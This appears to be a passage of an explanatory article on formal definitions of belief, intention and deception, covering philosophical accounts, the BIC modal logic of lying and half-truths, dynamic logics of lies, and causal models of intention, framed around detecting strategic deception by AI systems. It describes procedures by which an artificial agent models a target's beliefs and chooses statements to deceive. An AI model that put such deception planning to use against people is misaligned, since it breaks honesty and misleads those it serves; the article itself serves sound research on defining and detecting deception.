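# Unifying Intention, Belief and Deception in Formal Models of Agents

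## What belief, intention and deception mean before they are formalised

Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, but neither belief nor intention has an agreed definition. This seldom causes problems between people, who can disagree about what a belief is and still mostly agree about who believes what, but it matters a good deal for artificial agents. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody can tell strategic deception by an AI system from simpler behaviour without making claims about the system's beliefs and goals, and that such claims are hard to establish for the language models of the time. Researchers who want to say exactly when an agent deceives have therefore tried to define all three notions in a single formal model.

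The definitions have to capture everyday cases like one that James Edwin Mahon takes from Immanuel Kant in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in which someone packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Suppose a householder packs where the gardener, whom she suspects, can see her through the window. He concludes that the house will be empty, comes back that night and finds her waiting in the kitchen.

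To say that she deceived him is to say more than that he saw a bag and wrongly concluded that she was leaving. If she really had been leaving and a cancelled train had kept her at home, he would have made a reasonable inference that turned out to be false. If she had been sorting old clothes for a charity shop, unaware that he was watching, he would have misled himself. If he had seen through the trick and stayed away, she would have tried to deceive him and failed. The bag and the window are the same in every case, but the cases differ in what she believed, what she was trying to do, and what he ended up believing.

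### Deceiving and lying

Call the agent that deceives the deceiver and the agent it deceives the target. On the traditional definition, as Mahon gives it, a deceiver deceives a target about a proposition p when:

1. the deceiver intentionally causes the target to believe p;
2. p is false; and
3. the deceiver knows or believes that p is false.

The philosopher Thomas Carson weakens the third condition, requiring only that the deceiver does not believe p to be true. The two versions differ for people who have no opinion about p. Suppose Michael has no view about the condition of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, when in fact it is dangerous. Michael deceives Gertrude on Carson's version but not on the traditional one. Mahon doubts that such cases require a change to the traditional version, and the disagreement gets harder to settle once belief comes in degrees.

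Both versions are narrower than the dictionary definition, on which to deceive is to cause a false belief. By that standard, a white object deceives anyone who sees it under red light. Steffi also deceives Paul if she tells him about a talk on Lewis, meaning David Lewis, and he comes to expect one on C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers call this inadvertent deception, but many others say that Steffi misled Paul and reserve "deceive" for what people do on purpose. The traditional definition still applies quite broadly, to anything that can have beliefs. Mahon mentions chimpanzees, dogs and infants as possible cases. It does not exclude machines, provided they can have the relevant beliefs and intentions.

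Philosophers have proposed further changes to the definition of deception. One would include sustaining an existing false belief as well as causing a new one. Another would require the deceiver to influence beliefs through evidence. On this view, if Andrew makes Ben believe in vampires by operating on his brain, he has not deceived him. A more doubtful proposal would count hiding the truth as deception even when no false belief results. Mahon replies that ignorance is different from error, since someone can have no idea what the capital of Estonia is without believing that it is Riga.

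A lie, on the definition Mahon treats as traditional, is a statement that its speaker believes false, made to someone so that they will believe it. (Some philosophers drop the requirement that the speaker aim to be believed, so that a guilty witness who says "I did not do it" to a court that plainly knows better still counts as lying.) A lie does not have to deceive anyone. If Sophie says she has no homework and Nicole doesn't believe her, Sophie has still lied. A lie does not have to be false either. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade Gris is hiding in the cemetery, thinking that Gris is somewhere else. Gris turns out to be in the cemetery, so the prisoner lied even though his interrogators formed a true belief.

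"Deceive", by contrast, is a success verb, like "win", so an agent who produces no false belief has only attempted to deceive. An agent can also deceive without lying. The householder made no statement, and a speaker can deceive even with a statement she believes to be true. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her old boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for a fortnight. Her answer is true, but it suggests that she hasn't seen him, when in fact she went out with him last night.

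### Belief, credence and acceptance

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than everyday speech does. Eric Schwitzgebel, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), describes it as roughly the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case. It requires no reflection, so the gardener still believes that the house is empty while he is thinking about the lock on the back door. What he believes is a proposition, which is the sort of thing a sentence expresses. Belief is one of several attitudes he can take to it, since he could instead hope or fear that the house is empty. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the attitude matters as much as the proposition when the agent is an AI system, because believing that a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal.

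Belief in this sense is all or nothing. A credence is instead a degree of confidence in a proposition, expressed as a probability from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Bets are the usual way to determine a credence. For example, someone with a credence of 0.75 that a restaurant is open thinks it three times as likely to be open as closed, and should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed.

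Lottery cases are a problem for the view that believing p is just having a credence in p above some threshold. A woman with one ticket out of ten thousand has a credence of 0.9999 that her ticket will lose, but some people find it natural to say that she does not believe it will lose, since she treats the question as open. She does believe that her son is at school, with a credence of perhaps 0.98. Any threshold low enough for her to count as believing that her son is at school also makes her count as believing that her ticket will lose. Not everyone shares the intuition about the ticket, but those who do have to reject the simple threshold view and explain in some other way how belief and credence are related.

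To accept a proposition is to act as though one knew it to be true, whatever one's credence in it. Acceptance is more a matter of choice than belief is, and it goes with a particular task. Bas van Fraassen holds that scientists often accept a theory, by no longer testing it and building their research on it, without believing that it is literally true. Michael Bratman gives an example of belief without acceptance. Someone about to climb a ladder may believe that it is stable but not accept that it is until they have shaken it, because a fall would be so harmful.

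The gardener may be sure that the house is empty. He may think it 60 per cent likely and go in because the silver is worth the risk. Or he may have no firm view and decide to plan his evening as if nobody were home. He climbs through the window in each case, but whether he has a false belief depends on which of these states the definition of deception counts as belief. That in turn determines whether the householder deceived him or only tempted him.

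### Intention

Kieran Setiya opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) with three guises of intention, and the householder shows all of them. On Thursday she has an intention for the future, to catch the thief on Saturday. On Saturday she packs the bag with the intention of making him think that she is leaving. She also packs it intentionally, rather than by accident. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* shaped the subject, thought it implausible that the word merely has three meanings, and philosophers since then have put much of their work into explaining how the three are related.

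Bratman's account starts from intentions for the future. He holds that an intention differs even from a very strong desire because it involves a commitment to act. A desire is only one influence on conduct, while an intention controls it. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015), a survey of logics for belief, desire and intention, illustrates the idea with a trip. In autumn someone forms the intention to visit Paris in spring. Her plan is partial at first, with no date, train or hotel, and she fills it in over the following months. She does not reconsider every morning whether to go. Agents have limited time to think, and one that kept recomputing its best course of action would never get anything done. She drops the intention once she has made the trip, comes to believe that she can't, or gives up some further aim that the trip was meant to serve.

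Bratman adds that intentions should be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs, and that an agent who intends an end should also intend whatever it believes necessary for that end. Philosophers still argue about why these requirements bind anyone, and a few think they don't. The second requirement suggests one way deception can arise, since a practical plan can require an intention about what another person believes. The householder intends to catch the thief on Saturday and believes he will come only if he thinks the house is empty. Under this requirement, she should intend that he think so, unless she drops the plan or changes her mind about him.

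Deception does not require planning ahead and often happens on the spur of the moment. The sense of intention that bears most directly on its definition is the intention with which someone acts. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formalises this sense in terms of the agent's reasons for choosing its action, and sets aside intentions for the future.

This brings in the distinction between what an agent intends and what it merely foresees. An intended outcome is part of the agent's reason for choosing its action, while a side effect is an outcome that the agent foresees but does not act in order to bring about. Anscombe imagines a man who is paid to pump water into a house's cistern and keeps pumping after he discovers that the water is poisoned. He knows that it will poison the people inside, but he isn't pumping in order to harm them. Setiya observes that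 the man nevertheless poisons them intentionally, so an agent can do intentionally something that it did not intend. This makes the word "intentionally" in the definition of deception ambiguous. Suppose the householder knows that her neighbour will also see the bag and think she has gone away, but his false belief does not help her plan. Whether she deceives him too depends on whether causing a false belief as a side effect counts as deception.

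### Why the definitions have to fit inside one another

Belief enters the definition of deception twice, once for each agent, and one of these beliefs lies inside an intention. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, have a compact way to write this. They use modal operators, logical symbols that turn a sentence p into a sentence about some agent's attitude to p. B<sub>b</sub> p reads "b believes p", and I<sub>a</sub> p reads "a intends p". Operators can stack, so

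I<sub>a</sub> B<sub>b</sub> p

reads "a intends that b believes p". Let a be the deceiver and b the target. The traditional definition adds that p is false, that b does believe it, and that B<sub>a</sub> ¬p: the deceiver believes that p is false. Carson's variant has ¬B<sub>a</sub> p instead, so that the deceiver merely lacks the belief that p. (Neither formula expresses the causal part, that the deceiver brought the target's belief about.)

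Because deception involves an intention about another agent's belief, a formal model cannot simply take separate theories of belief and intention and combine them in a definition of deception. The theory of intention must apply to the beliefs that the theory of belief describes. If it covers only outcomes such as the final position of a robot's arm, it cannot be used to define deception until someone shows that another agent's believing p is also an outcome that an action can bring about.

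The intention to deceive also depends on the deceiver's beliefs. The householder packs the bag because she believes that seeing it will make the gardener believe she is leaving. Thormann includes this kind of belief in the definition given in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*. A strategic deceiver has a desire-like state aimed at the target's coming to believe p, and a belief-like state that its behaviour will bring this about. Bluffing in poker has the same structure because, as Smith and colleagues put it, a player with different beliefs about the opponent would act differently.

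The two agents therefore have to appear in one model, with "belief" meaning the same thing throughout. If the deceiver's intention concerned the target's credence but success were judged by the target's acceptance, a deceiver could bring about something other than what they intended and still count as successful. Sakama and colleagues note that whether a speaker is sincere or lying depends only on the speaker's own belief and intention, so a model of lying, unlike a model of deception, can leave open what the hearer ends up thinking.

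All this assumes that the agents have beliefs in the first place, and philosophers disagree about what that takes. Representationalists hold that to believe p is to have an internal state that represents p and plays a certain role, for instance by being available for inference and for working out how to get what one wants. Jerry Fodor thought that these states were sentences in an inner language of thought. Interpretationists hold that an agent believes p if ascribing the belief best explains or predicts the agent. Daniel Dennett's name for the method is the intentional stance: credit the system with beliefs and desires, assume that it acts rationally on them, and see what follows. If Heddy boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and lays in food, the belief that a hurricane may be coming ties the whole pattern together, and for Dennett there is nothing more to having the belief than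 fitting such a pattern. The two views come apart over a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early although nothing in its code represents that policy. An interpretationist can say that it believes in getting the queen out early. A strict representationalist cannot. (Functionalists, who define a belief by its typical causes and effects, turn up on both sides.)

For deception, the choice affects what would count as evidence. A representationalist has to find the right state inside the deceiver. Smith and colleagues take the interpretationist view, that an explicit representation may be enough for belief but is not necessary. Interpretationists can also draw on more than outward behaviour. Chalmers contrasts Donald Davidson, whose interpreter has only behaviour to go on, with David Lewis, who allows the interpreter every physical fact about the agent. A difficulty for interpretationism,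 which Dennett and Davidson both accept, is that incompatible interpretations may fit an agent equally well, and there may then be no fact about which is right. If two such interpretations differ over whether an agent believed its own false statement, there may be no fact about whether it deceived anyone or just made a mistake.

Researchers have tried to supply the missing definitions in four ways. Sakama and colleagues use modal logic. Ward and colleagues use causal models, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) gives that approach's definitions of belief and deception. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) considers whether a system's signals induce false beliefs that benefit the system, without referring to the deceiver's mental states. Thormann defines belief-like and desire-like states by their function inside the system. The approaches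 conflict over which notion of belief is involved in deception, what the deceiver must intend, and how much an observer can infer about belief and intention from behaviour.

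## One logic with operators for believing, intending and communicating

Modal logic suits the definition of deception because its operators can be nested to any depth. The same rules apply at every depth, so there is no need to show separately that one agent can intend another agent's belief. Philosophers' prose definitions can also be written as formulas, and a proof can then settle whether one implies another. Sakama (2011), in *Logical Definitions of Lying*, compared twelve philosophical definitions of lying this way.

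There was also a practical reason to want such a logic. In FIPA-ACL, a standard language for messages between software agents, an agent may inform another of something only if it believes it. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, point out that this makes every well-formed assertion sincere, so the language cannot represent a lie.

### Possible worlds

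A possible world is one complete way things could be, so every sentence is either true or false at it. An agent believes p at a world if p is true at every world compatible with what the agent believes there. Logicians picture compatibility as arrows from each world to the worlds the agent has not ruled out.

Two worlds are enough to model the householder and the gardener on Saturday night. In Home, the actual world, she is waiting in the kitchen, and in Away the house is empty. The gardener has ruled out Home, so from either world his only arrow leads to Away. The house is empty there, so he wrongly believes that it is empty. The householder knows where she is, so from each world her only arrow leads back to that world.

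Each operator in a formula is one step along the arrows, so we find what she believes about his beliefs by following her arrow and then his. From Home, her arrow leads back to Home and his leads from there to Away, so she believes that he believes the house is empty. In the other order, his arrow leads from Home to Away and hers leads from Away back to Away, so he believes that she believes the house is empty.

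Intentions have their own arrows, which lead to the worlds compatible with what the agent intends. Suppose Home is the only world that fits the householder's plan. In that world, the gardener believes the house is empty, so the householder intends him to believe it.

### The axioms of BIC

Sakama and colleagues call their logic BIC after its three operators. B and I are the operators for belief and intention, and C<sub>ab</sub> p reads "a communicates p to b". Communication here covers any way of informing someone, with or without words. (On a generous reading it even covers packing a bag in front of a window, which would make the householder a liar, although she made no statement.)

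Belief obeys four axioms, which logicians together call KD45:

- K: B<sub>a</sub> p ∧ B<sub>a</sub>(p → q) → B<sub>a</sub> q. Agents believe whatever follows from their beliefs.
- D: ¬B<sub>a</sub>(p ∧ ¬p). Agents never believe a contradiction.
- 4: B<sub>a</sub> p → B<sub>a</sub> B<sub>a</sub> p. An agent that believes p believes that it does.
- 5: ¬B<sub>a</sub> p → B<sub>a</sub> ¬B<sub>a</sub> p. An agent that does not believe p believes that it does not.

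K holds in any model with arrows, and each of the other axioms corresponds to a condition on the arrows. D requires at least one arrow out of every world. Under 4, if arrows lead from u to v and from v to w, one also leads from u to w. Under 5, if arrows lead from u to both v and w, one also leads from v to w. The gardener's arrows meet all three conditions. KD45 idealises belief considerably, and *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes it as the standard abstract account of idealised belief.

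KD45 has no axiom that beliefs are true, because with one nobody could be deceived. Logics of knowledge have such an axiom, which causes trouble when lying is defined in terms of knowledge. Caminada's *Truth, Lies and BS* had earlier defined a lie as a statement the speaker knows to be false. By that definition, the prisoner in Sartre's story did not lie when he sent his interrogators to the cemetery. Gris was there, so the prisoner could not have known that he wasn't.

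The operators for intention and communication obey only the axioms K and D. An agent's intentions must be consistent, for example, but the agent need not intend to have them. Under K, an agent also intends everything that follows logically from what it intends, which makes it harder to distinguish intended outcomes from side effects.

The remaining axioms are bridges between the operators. Two of them give agents perfect access to their own intentions:

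I<sub>a</sub> p → B<sub>a</sub> I<sub>a</sub> p

¬I<sub>a</sub> p → B<sub>a</sub> ¬I<sub>a</sub> p

A matching pair does the same for what an agent communicates. It follows that anyone who lies believes that they are lying, so BIC cannot represent a liar who is confused about her own motives. A last pair connects communication with intention. If a communicates p, then a intends to communicate it, which rules out slips of the tongue. If a does not communicate p, then a intends not to, which I can't interpret in a satisfactory way.

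A woman reading on a train would have to intend to withhold each of the countless things she is not telling the man opposite.

### From sincere statements to half-truths

A speaker a sincerely communicates p to b when C<sub>ab</sub> p ∧ B<sub>a</sub> p. The communication is intentional as well if a also wants to be believed, which adds I<sub>a</sub> B<sub>b</sub> p. A lie keeps the communication and the intention but reverses the belief:

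C<sub>ab</sub> p ∧ B<sub>a</sub> ¬p ∧ I<sub>a</sub> B<sub>b</sub> p

Nothing in the formula requires p to be false, so Sartre's prisoner did lie.

Some liars don't expect the hearer to believe the statement itself. Sakama and colleagues take an example from Mahon in which a crime boss discovers that a member of his organisation is an undercover FBI agent, and tells the agent that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss can't intend the agent to believe this, since the agent is an informant, but he can intend the agent to think that the boss believes it. Here the last condition becomes I<sub>a</sub> B<sub>b</sub> B<sub>a</sub> p, and Sakama and colleagues call the result a lie about truthfulness. If communicating p always communicates "I believe p" too, then a lie about truthfulness is an ordinary lie about the speaker's own belief. The boss communicates that he believes there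 are no informants, believes that he doesn't believe this, and intends the agent to think that he does.

People usually lie for the sake of something further. Suppose a salesperson wants a customer to conclude that he will buy a product (q), and tells him that its quality is high (p). She lies with the objective q if she:

1. intends him to believe q;
2. does not believe that he already believes q;
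3. believes that he believes p → q;
4. believes that p is false; and
5. communicates p to him.

A speaker who tells a lie with an objective need not intend the hearer to believe p. For example, a woman might get rid of a telephone salesman by saying that she has something on the stove. She may not care whether he believes her, as long as he concludes that she can't talk. So a lie with an objective is not always a lie by the first definition, despite its name.

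Bullshit, in the sense that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word, is a statement made without regard for whether it is true. In BIC it is a statement whose speaker believes neither it nor its negation:

C<sub>ab</sub> p ∧ ¬B<sub>a</sub> p ∧ ¬B<sub>a</sub> ¬p

A financial consultant who charges by the hour may recommend shares without knowing whether they are a good buy or caring whether the client thinks they are, as long as the advice sounds expert. A salesperson on commission who praises a product he knows nothing about does want the customer to believe him. Adding the condition I<sub>a</sub> B<sub>b</sub> p, which means that a intends b to believe p, gives intentional bullshit, which covers the salesperson.

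These definitions imply that whenever a communicates p to b (C<sub>ab</sub> p) and intends b to believe p (I<sub>a</sub> B<sub>b</sub> p), a is being intentionally sincere, lying, or intentionally bullshitting.

1. Either B<sub>a</sub> p or ¬B<sub>a</sub> p. If B<sub>a</sub> p, then a communicates p, believes it and intends b to believe it, which is intentional sincere communication.
2. If ¬B<sub>a</sub> p, then either B<sub>a</sub> ¬p or ¬B<sub>a</sub> ¬p. If B<sub>a</sub> ¬p, all the conditions for a lie hold.
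3. If ¬B<sub>a</sub> p and ¬B<sub>a</sub> ¬p, then a is bullshitting, and by assumption a intends b to believe p, so the bullshit is intentional.

The converse is immediate, because each of the three definitions includes both assumptions. The cases also can't overlap, because a bullshitting agent by definition believes neither p nor ¬p, and an agent who was both sincere and lying about p would believe both, which D rules out.

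An agent can also mislead by keeping quiet. In BIC, a withholds p from b when a believes p, does not communicate it, and intends b not to believe it:

¬C<sub>ab</sub> p ∧ B<sub>a</sub> p ∧ I<sub>a</sub> ¬B<sub>b</sub> p

A job applicant who says nothing about a criminal record fits this, and so does someone who won't tell a burglar where the jewellery is. BIC cannot distinguish the two cases because it has no operator for obligation. Anyone who lies that p also withholds ¬p, because a speaker who communicates p does not communicate ¬p (by axiom D for communication), and a speaker who intends b to believe p thereby intends b not to believe ¬p.

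A half-truth is a sincere statement from which the speaker expects the hearer to draw a false conclusion. For example, a man who hopes to marry his girlfriend tells her that he has a permanent job, without mentioning that the company is nearly bankrupt. Let p be "he has a permanent job" and q "he will have a stable income". He communicates p, believes it and intends her to believe it. He also believes that she believes p → q, and does not believe that she already believes q. He believes that q is false but does not tell her this, and he intends her to believe q. The answer about Valentino's mononucleosis has the same structure.

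### Honesty and the ranking of dishonest acts

In all these formulas, B<sub>b</sub> occurs only inside a's beliefs and intentions, so whether a is honest depends only on what a does and thinks. Sincere communication can still be dishonest. A half-truth meets the definition of intentional sincere communication, but Sakama and colleagues classify it as dishonest because the speaker wants the hearer to draw a false conclusion.

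Icard and colleagues use a much simpler model, with no nested beliefs and no intention to deceive. They call a speaker honest if she believes what she asserts and dishonest if she doesn't. This is enough for their purpose, which is to evaluate one agent's choice of words. In their version of Sartre's story, the prisoner first says Gris is in Madrid, which is false and protects him, and then says he is in the cemetery, which is true and gets Gris killed. The prisoner believes both statements are false, so both are dishonest. Both lies are permissible if judged by their expected outcomes, but only the first is if they are judged by their actual outcomes. Because the model leaves out intention, it cannot distinguish a lie from a joke, and it classifies a half-truth as honest.

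Sakama and colleagues also rank the dishonest acts, with lying the worst, followed by bullshitting, withholding information and telling a half-truth. An agent should not commit a worse act when a milder one would achieve the same objective. It should also lie, bullshit and withhold no more than it needs to, partly because bigger lies are easier to detect. If agents follow these maxims, an agent caught lying has shown a willingness to commit all four acts, but catching one in a half-truth is no reason to expect it to lie. A lawyer, for example, may tell half-truths and withhold damaging facts but refuse to lie.

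The ranking does not follow from the axioms of BIC, and philosophers dispute it. Lycan, in *The morality of deception*, argues that no good argument shows that lying is worse, other things being equal, than deceiving by implication. He thinks the important distinction is between misleading people and merely leaving them uninformed. On that view, half-truths would rank close to lies and withholding information would be milder than either, the reverse of what Sakama and colleagues propose. Fallis, in *Lying and omissions*, holds that half-truths and lies of omission can be as misleading and dangerous as outright lies. He adds that silence can itself be a lie where people would take it as a communication.

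### Why deception needs a causal connective

Deception depends on what happens to the target, so it needs more than these definitions supply. The obvious step is to add the target's belief as a further condition. O'Neill, in an earlier logic that Sakama and colleagues discuss, defined deception as

I<sub>a</sub> B<sub>b</sub> p ∧ B<sub>a</sub> ¬p ∧ B<sub>b</sub> p

so that a intends b to believe p, a believes that p is false, and b believes p. Suppose that the householder has decided to make the gardener think she is leaving but has not yet done anything about it. A neighbour with his dates muddled tells the gardener that she has already gone. All three conditions hold, and she has not deceived anyone.

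Adding an act of communication does not solve the problem. She might tell the gardener that she is leaving, but he might distrust her and go on believing it only because of the neighbour. He would then believe what she wanted him to believe, but not because of her lie.

Sakama and colleagues therefore introduce a connective ⇒, where p ⇒ q reads "q is a consequence of p" and implies that both p and q are true. Deception by lying is then

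LIE<sub>ab</sub>(p) ⇒ B<sub>b</sub> p

where LIE<sub>ab</sub>(p) abbreviates the three conditions for a lie. Deception by intentional bullshit has the same form. A half-truth deceives if it results in the target's believing the false conclusion, and withholding p deceives if it results in the target's believing ¬p. The definitions also cover a lie that keeps an existing belief alive.

The formula for deception by lying omits one condition of the traditional definition, that p is false, though it does require the deceiver to believe that p is false. By this formula, Sartre's prisoner counts as deceiving his interrogators about the cemetery even though they end up with a true belief. Adding ¬p to the formula would fix this.

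The meaning of ⇒ is a harder problem. Sakama and colleagues make p ⇒ q true at a world if q is true at every p-world "selected" relative to it, and they do not develop the logic further. The meaning of ⇒ therefore depends on which worlds are selected. If only the actual world is selected, p ⇒ q means no more than p ∧ q, and the gardener who believes his neighbour again counts as a victim of the householder's lie. Getting the case right requires knowing what he would have believed if she had not lied, and nothing in BIC determines this.

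Another option is an operator for action. Firozabadi and colleagues write E<sub>a</sub> p for "a brings it about that p" and count B<sub>a</sub> ¬p ∧ E<sub>a</sub> B<sub>b</sub> p as deception. This definition requires a to cause b's belief but doesn't restrict how, so it covers Andrew's operation on Ben's brain as well as lies.

### Deception by commission and by omission

The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan distinguished eight kinds of deception in 1977. There are four changes that a deceiver can make to a target's beliefs, and the deceiver can either cause each one (commission) or allow it to happen (omission). The householder could provide an example of every kind:

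| What happens to the target | The deceiver causes it | The deceiver allows it |
|---|---|---|
| He acquires a false belief | She packs a bag where he can see her | He sees a taxi that has come for a neighbour, thinks it is hers, and she says nothing |
| He keeps a false belief | He already thinks she is leaving, and she packs to keep him thinking so | He already thinks she is leaving, and she does not correct him |
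| He loses a true belief | He knows she will be home, and she drops conflicting hints until he has no idea | Someone else confuses him, and she leaves him confused |
| He fails to gain a true belief | She hides a letter that shows she will be home | The letter blows away before he reads it, and she lets it go |

Four of the eight leave the target ignorant rather than mistaken, so they are not deception on the traditional definition. Sarkadi (2024), in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, also reports an objection by the communication researcher Timothy Levine that listing the ways to deceive does not explain what deception is. Sarkadi prefers to define deception by the deceiver's intention and the goal that the false belief serves.

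Sakama and Caminada (2010), in *The Many Faces of Deception*, formalised these kinds in a modal logic of action and belief that goes back to the philosopher Ingmar Pörn. They defined commission and omission separately and treated intended deception as a further case. They also concluded that reasoning about deception is nonmonotonic, which means new information can overturn a conclusion without contradicting any of the premises, as cannot happen in classical logic. For example, if the gardener saw the householder pack, one may conclude that he will think she is leaving. If one then learns that he also saw her unpack, the conclusion no longer follows, although it is still true that he saw her pack.

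### Agents that believe too much and learn nothing

Sakama and colleagues acknowledge that BIC inherits some unrealistic features from possible-worlds semantics. A logical truth holds at every world, so every agent believes it, and by K every agent believes all the consequences of its beliefs. This property, called logical omniscience, excludes deception that works through bad reasoning. Sakama and colleagues mention Micah Clark's "lying machine", a program that reliably deceives ordinary people with arguments built around known cognitive illusions. Suppose a victim accepts premises that entail ¬q but falls for an argument that q. In BIC the victim would already believe ¬q, so D would prevent the victim from believing q.

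The operator B also causes problems because it is all-or-nothing. A speaker with a credence of 0.7 in her statement must count as either sincere or bullshitting, and BIC offers no way to decide which. Agents in BIC also believe the conjunction of everything they believe, which the lottery case makes hard to accept.

BIC also describes a single moment, so it cannot represent an agent coming to believe something. This causes a problem for the ranking of dishonest acts. Sakama and colleagues write the maxim against unnecessary lying as a formula: if *a* believes that a certain lie would make *b* believe *q*, and believes that bullshit would do so too, then *a* does not tell the lie. If *a* does tell the lie, with *q* as its objective, then by the introspection axioms she believes that she is telling it. If she also believes that telling it makes *b* believe *q*, then by K she believes that *b*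 believes *q*. But the definition of a lie with an objective requires that she does not believe this. So no one in BIC ever tells such a lie while believing that it works, and the formula is true of every agent, even one who lies at every opportunity. The problem arises because *b* lacks the belief before the lie and has it afterward, and the formula cannot express this change.

Sakama and colleagues say that a temporal or dynamic logic would be better suited than their own to changes in the hearer's beliefs. Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, had already built a dynamic logic in which a lie is an operation that turns one model into another. To lie that p, the speaker must believe that p is false. The operation leaves the speaker's arrows unchanged and deletes each of the target's arrows that leads to a world where the speaker does not believe p.

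The gardener can again serve as the example. Suppose that he starts out undecided, with arrows to both Home and Away, and the householder tells him that the house will be empty. At Home she does not believe this, so the operation deletes his arrows to Home and leaves only those to Away. The result is the model described earlier, in which he falsely believes that the house is empty and she knows better. Two axioms describe what each of them believes afterwards:

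[lie<sub>a</sub> p] B<sub>b</sub> q ↔ (B<sub>a</sub> ¬p → B<sub>b</sub> [truth<sub>a</sub> p] q)

[lie<sub>a</sub> p] B<sub>a</sub> q ↔ (B<sub>a</sub> ¬p → B<sub>a</sub> [lie<sub>a</sub> p] q)

The formula [lie<sub>a</sub> p] q means "after a lies that p, q is true", and [truth<sub>a</sub> p] q means the same for a sincere statement. After a lie, the target believes whatever he thought beforehand would be true after a sincere statement, while the liar believes whatever she thought would be true after a lie.

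The operation goes wrong if the gardener was already sure that she would be home. It then deletes his only arrow. This leaves no accessible world where a sentence could be false, so he believes everything, and his beliefs no longer satisfy D. Van Ditmarsch therefore distinguishes three kinds of target. One believes whatever he hears, even if his beliefs become inconsistent, another rejects anything that contradicts what he already believes, and the third revises his old beliefs to make room for the new one. Modeling the third kind also requires ranking worlds by how plausible the target finds them.

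A dynamic logic can also represent lies that BIC excludes. One example is the false statement "It is raining in Seville and you don't know it". To tell this lie in BIC's basic sense, the speaker would have to intend the hearer to believe both that it is raining and that he, the hearer, doesn't believe it is. No KD45 agent can believe both, so no speaker can intend this. For van Ditmarsch, the lie succeeds if the hearer comes to believe that it is raining, which means the second half of the statement stops being true.

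His longest example is a riddle in which Anne and Bill each hear a whole number and know that the two numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne truthfully says that she does not know Bill's number. Bill, who can't tell whether she has 2 or 4, lies and says that he knows hers. Anne reasons that he could know only if he had 1, because her first remark would then have ruled out 0 and left 2. She announces that she knows his number, but she is mistaken. Her announcement shows Bill that she believed him, which she could not have done if she had 4, so he now knows that she has 2 and his lie has become true.

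Van Ditmarsch's logic covers what a lie does to the target's beliefs, which BIC lacks. But he deliberately leaves out intention, which BIC has, so his logic does not cover what the liar was trying to achieve. Combining false belief with deception remains unfinished work in this tradition. *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* (2025) develops a new semantics for false belief but leaves agents that lie and deceive for future research.

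Fowler, Thieme and Licato do without possible worlds in *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes*. They use a calculus in which agents form beliefs at particular times by explicit rules of inference, and do not automatically believe everything that follows from their beliefs. In their example, a robot guarding a laboratory gets rid of a would-be thief by claiming that it no longer has the key. They count this as strategic deception only if the thief then acts as the robot wanted, which is a stronger requirement than that the thief form a false belief.

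A different line of work starts from how the deceiver chooses what to say. Sarkadi argues in *Deception* that a deceiver needs a theory of mind, a model of what the target believes and how the target reasons. If the deceiver wants the target to believe q, and knows that the target believes p → q, saying p is enough. If the target thinks the deceiver is a liar and believes the opposite of whatever he says, the deceiver can deceive by telling the truth.

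Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this into a procedure that a program can run. The deceiver adds each statement it could make to its model of the target's beliefs, works out what the target would conclude, and checks whether this is the false belief it wants to produce. It then estimates its chance of success by multiplying its estimate of the target's trust in it by its confidence in its model of the target, both expressed as probabilities. With values of 0.8 and 0.7, the estimate is 0.56. A "reckless" deceiver, which needs 0.25, goes ahead, while a "cautious" one, which needs 0.75, does not.

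In this model the target does learn something, and the deceiver's uncertainty affects its actions. Sarkadi and colleagues also hold that a false belief produced without any model of the target is an accident, not deception. But they do not say how to compute the probabilities, which measure trust and confidence rather than credence in what the agents believe. Belief itself is still all or nothing. The programmer also writes in the deceiver's aim as a desire, so the model can't be used to infer from an agent's choices which false beliefs it was trying to cause.

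## Intention as the reason for a choice in causal models

BIC has axioms for intention but doesn't specify when an agent has an intention. Inferring what an agent was trying to achieve from its choices requires defining intention in terms of other concepts. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown called the attempt to do this "the road to hell" in their textbook on multi-agent systems.

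Ward and colleagues define intention by what an agent expects and values. Suppose Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so their growth must be her reason for watering them. Turning this into a definition requires a model of both what actions cause and why an agent chooses them.

### Causal models that contain a decision

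A structural causal influence model is a graph of variables. An arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. Chance variables describe how the world turns out, a decision variable describes what the agent does, and utility variables are numbers that the agent wants to be high.

Ward and colleagues' main example is an algorithm that recommends videos. The user prefers comedy or drama, with probability 0.5 each. The recommender observes this preference and shows comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches anything addictive and anything that matches their preference, but nothing else. The recommender's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 if not. In the causal model, arrows run from the preference and the recommendation to whether the user watches, and from there to the utility. Another arrow, called an information link, runs from the preference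 to the recommendation and represents what the recommender can observe.

Every variable except the decision has a structural function, a rule that determines its value from the variables with arrows into it and a background variable that represents chance. A setting assigns a value to every background variable. Here there are two settings, one for each preference. A policy specifies what the agent does for each possible observation, and the policy and setting together determine every other value. The expected utility of a policy is its average utility over the settings, weighted by their probabilities.

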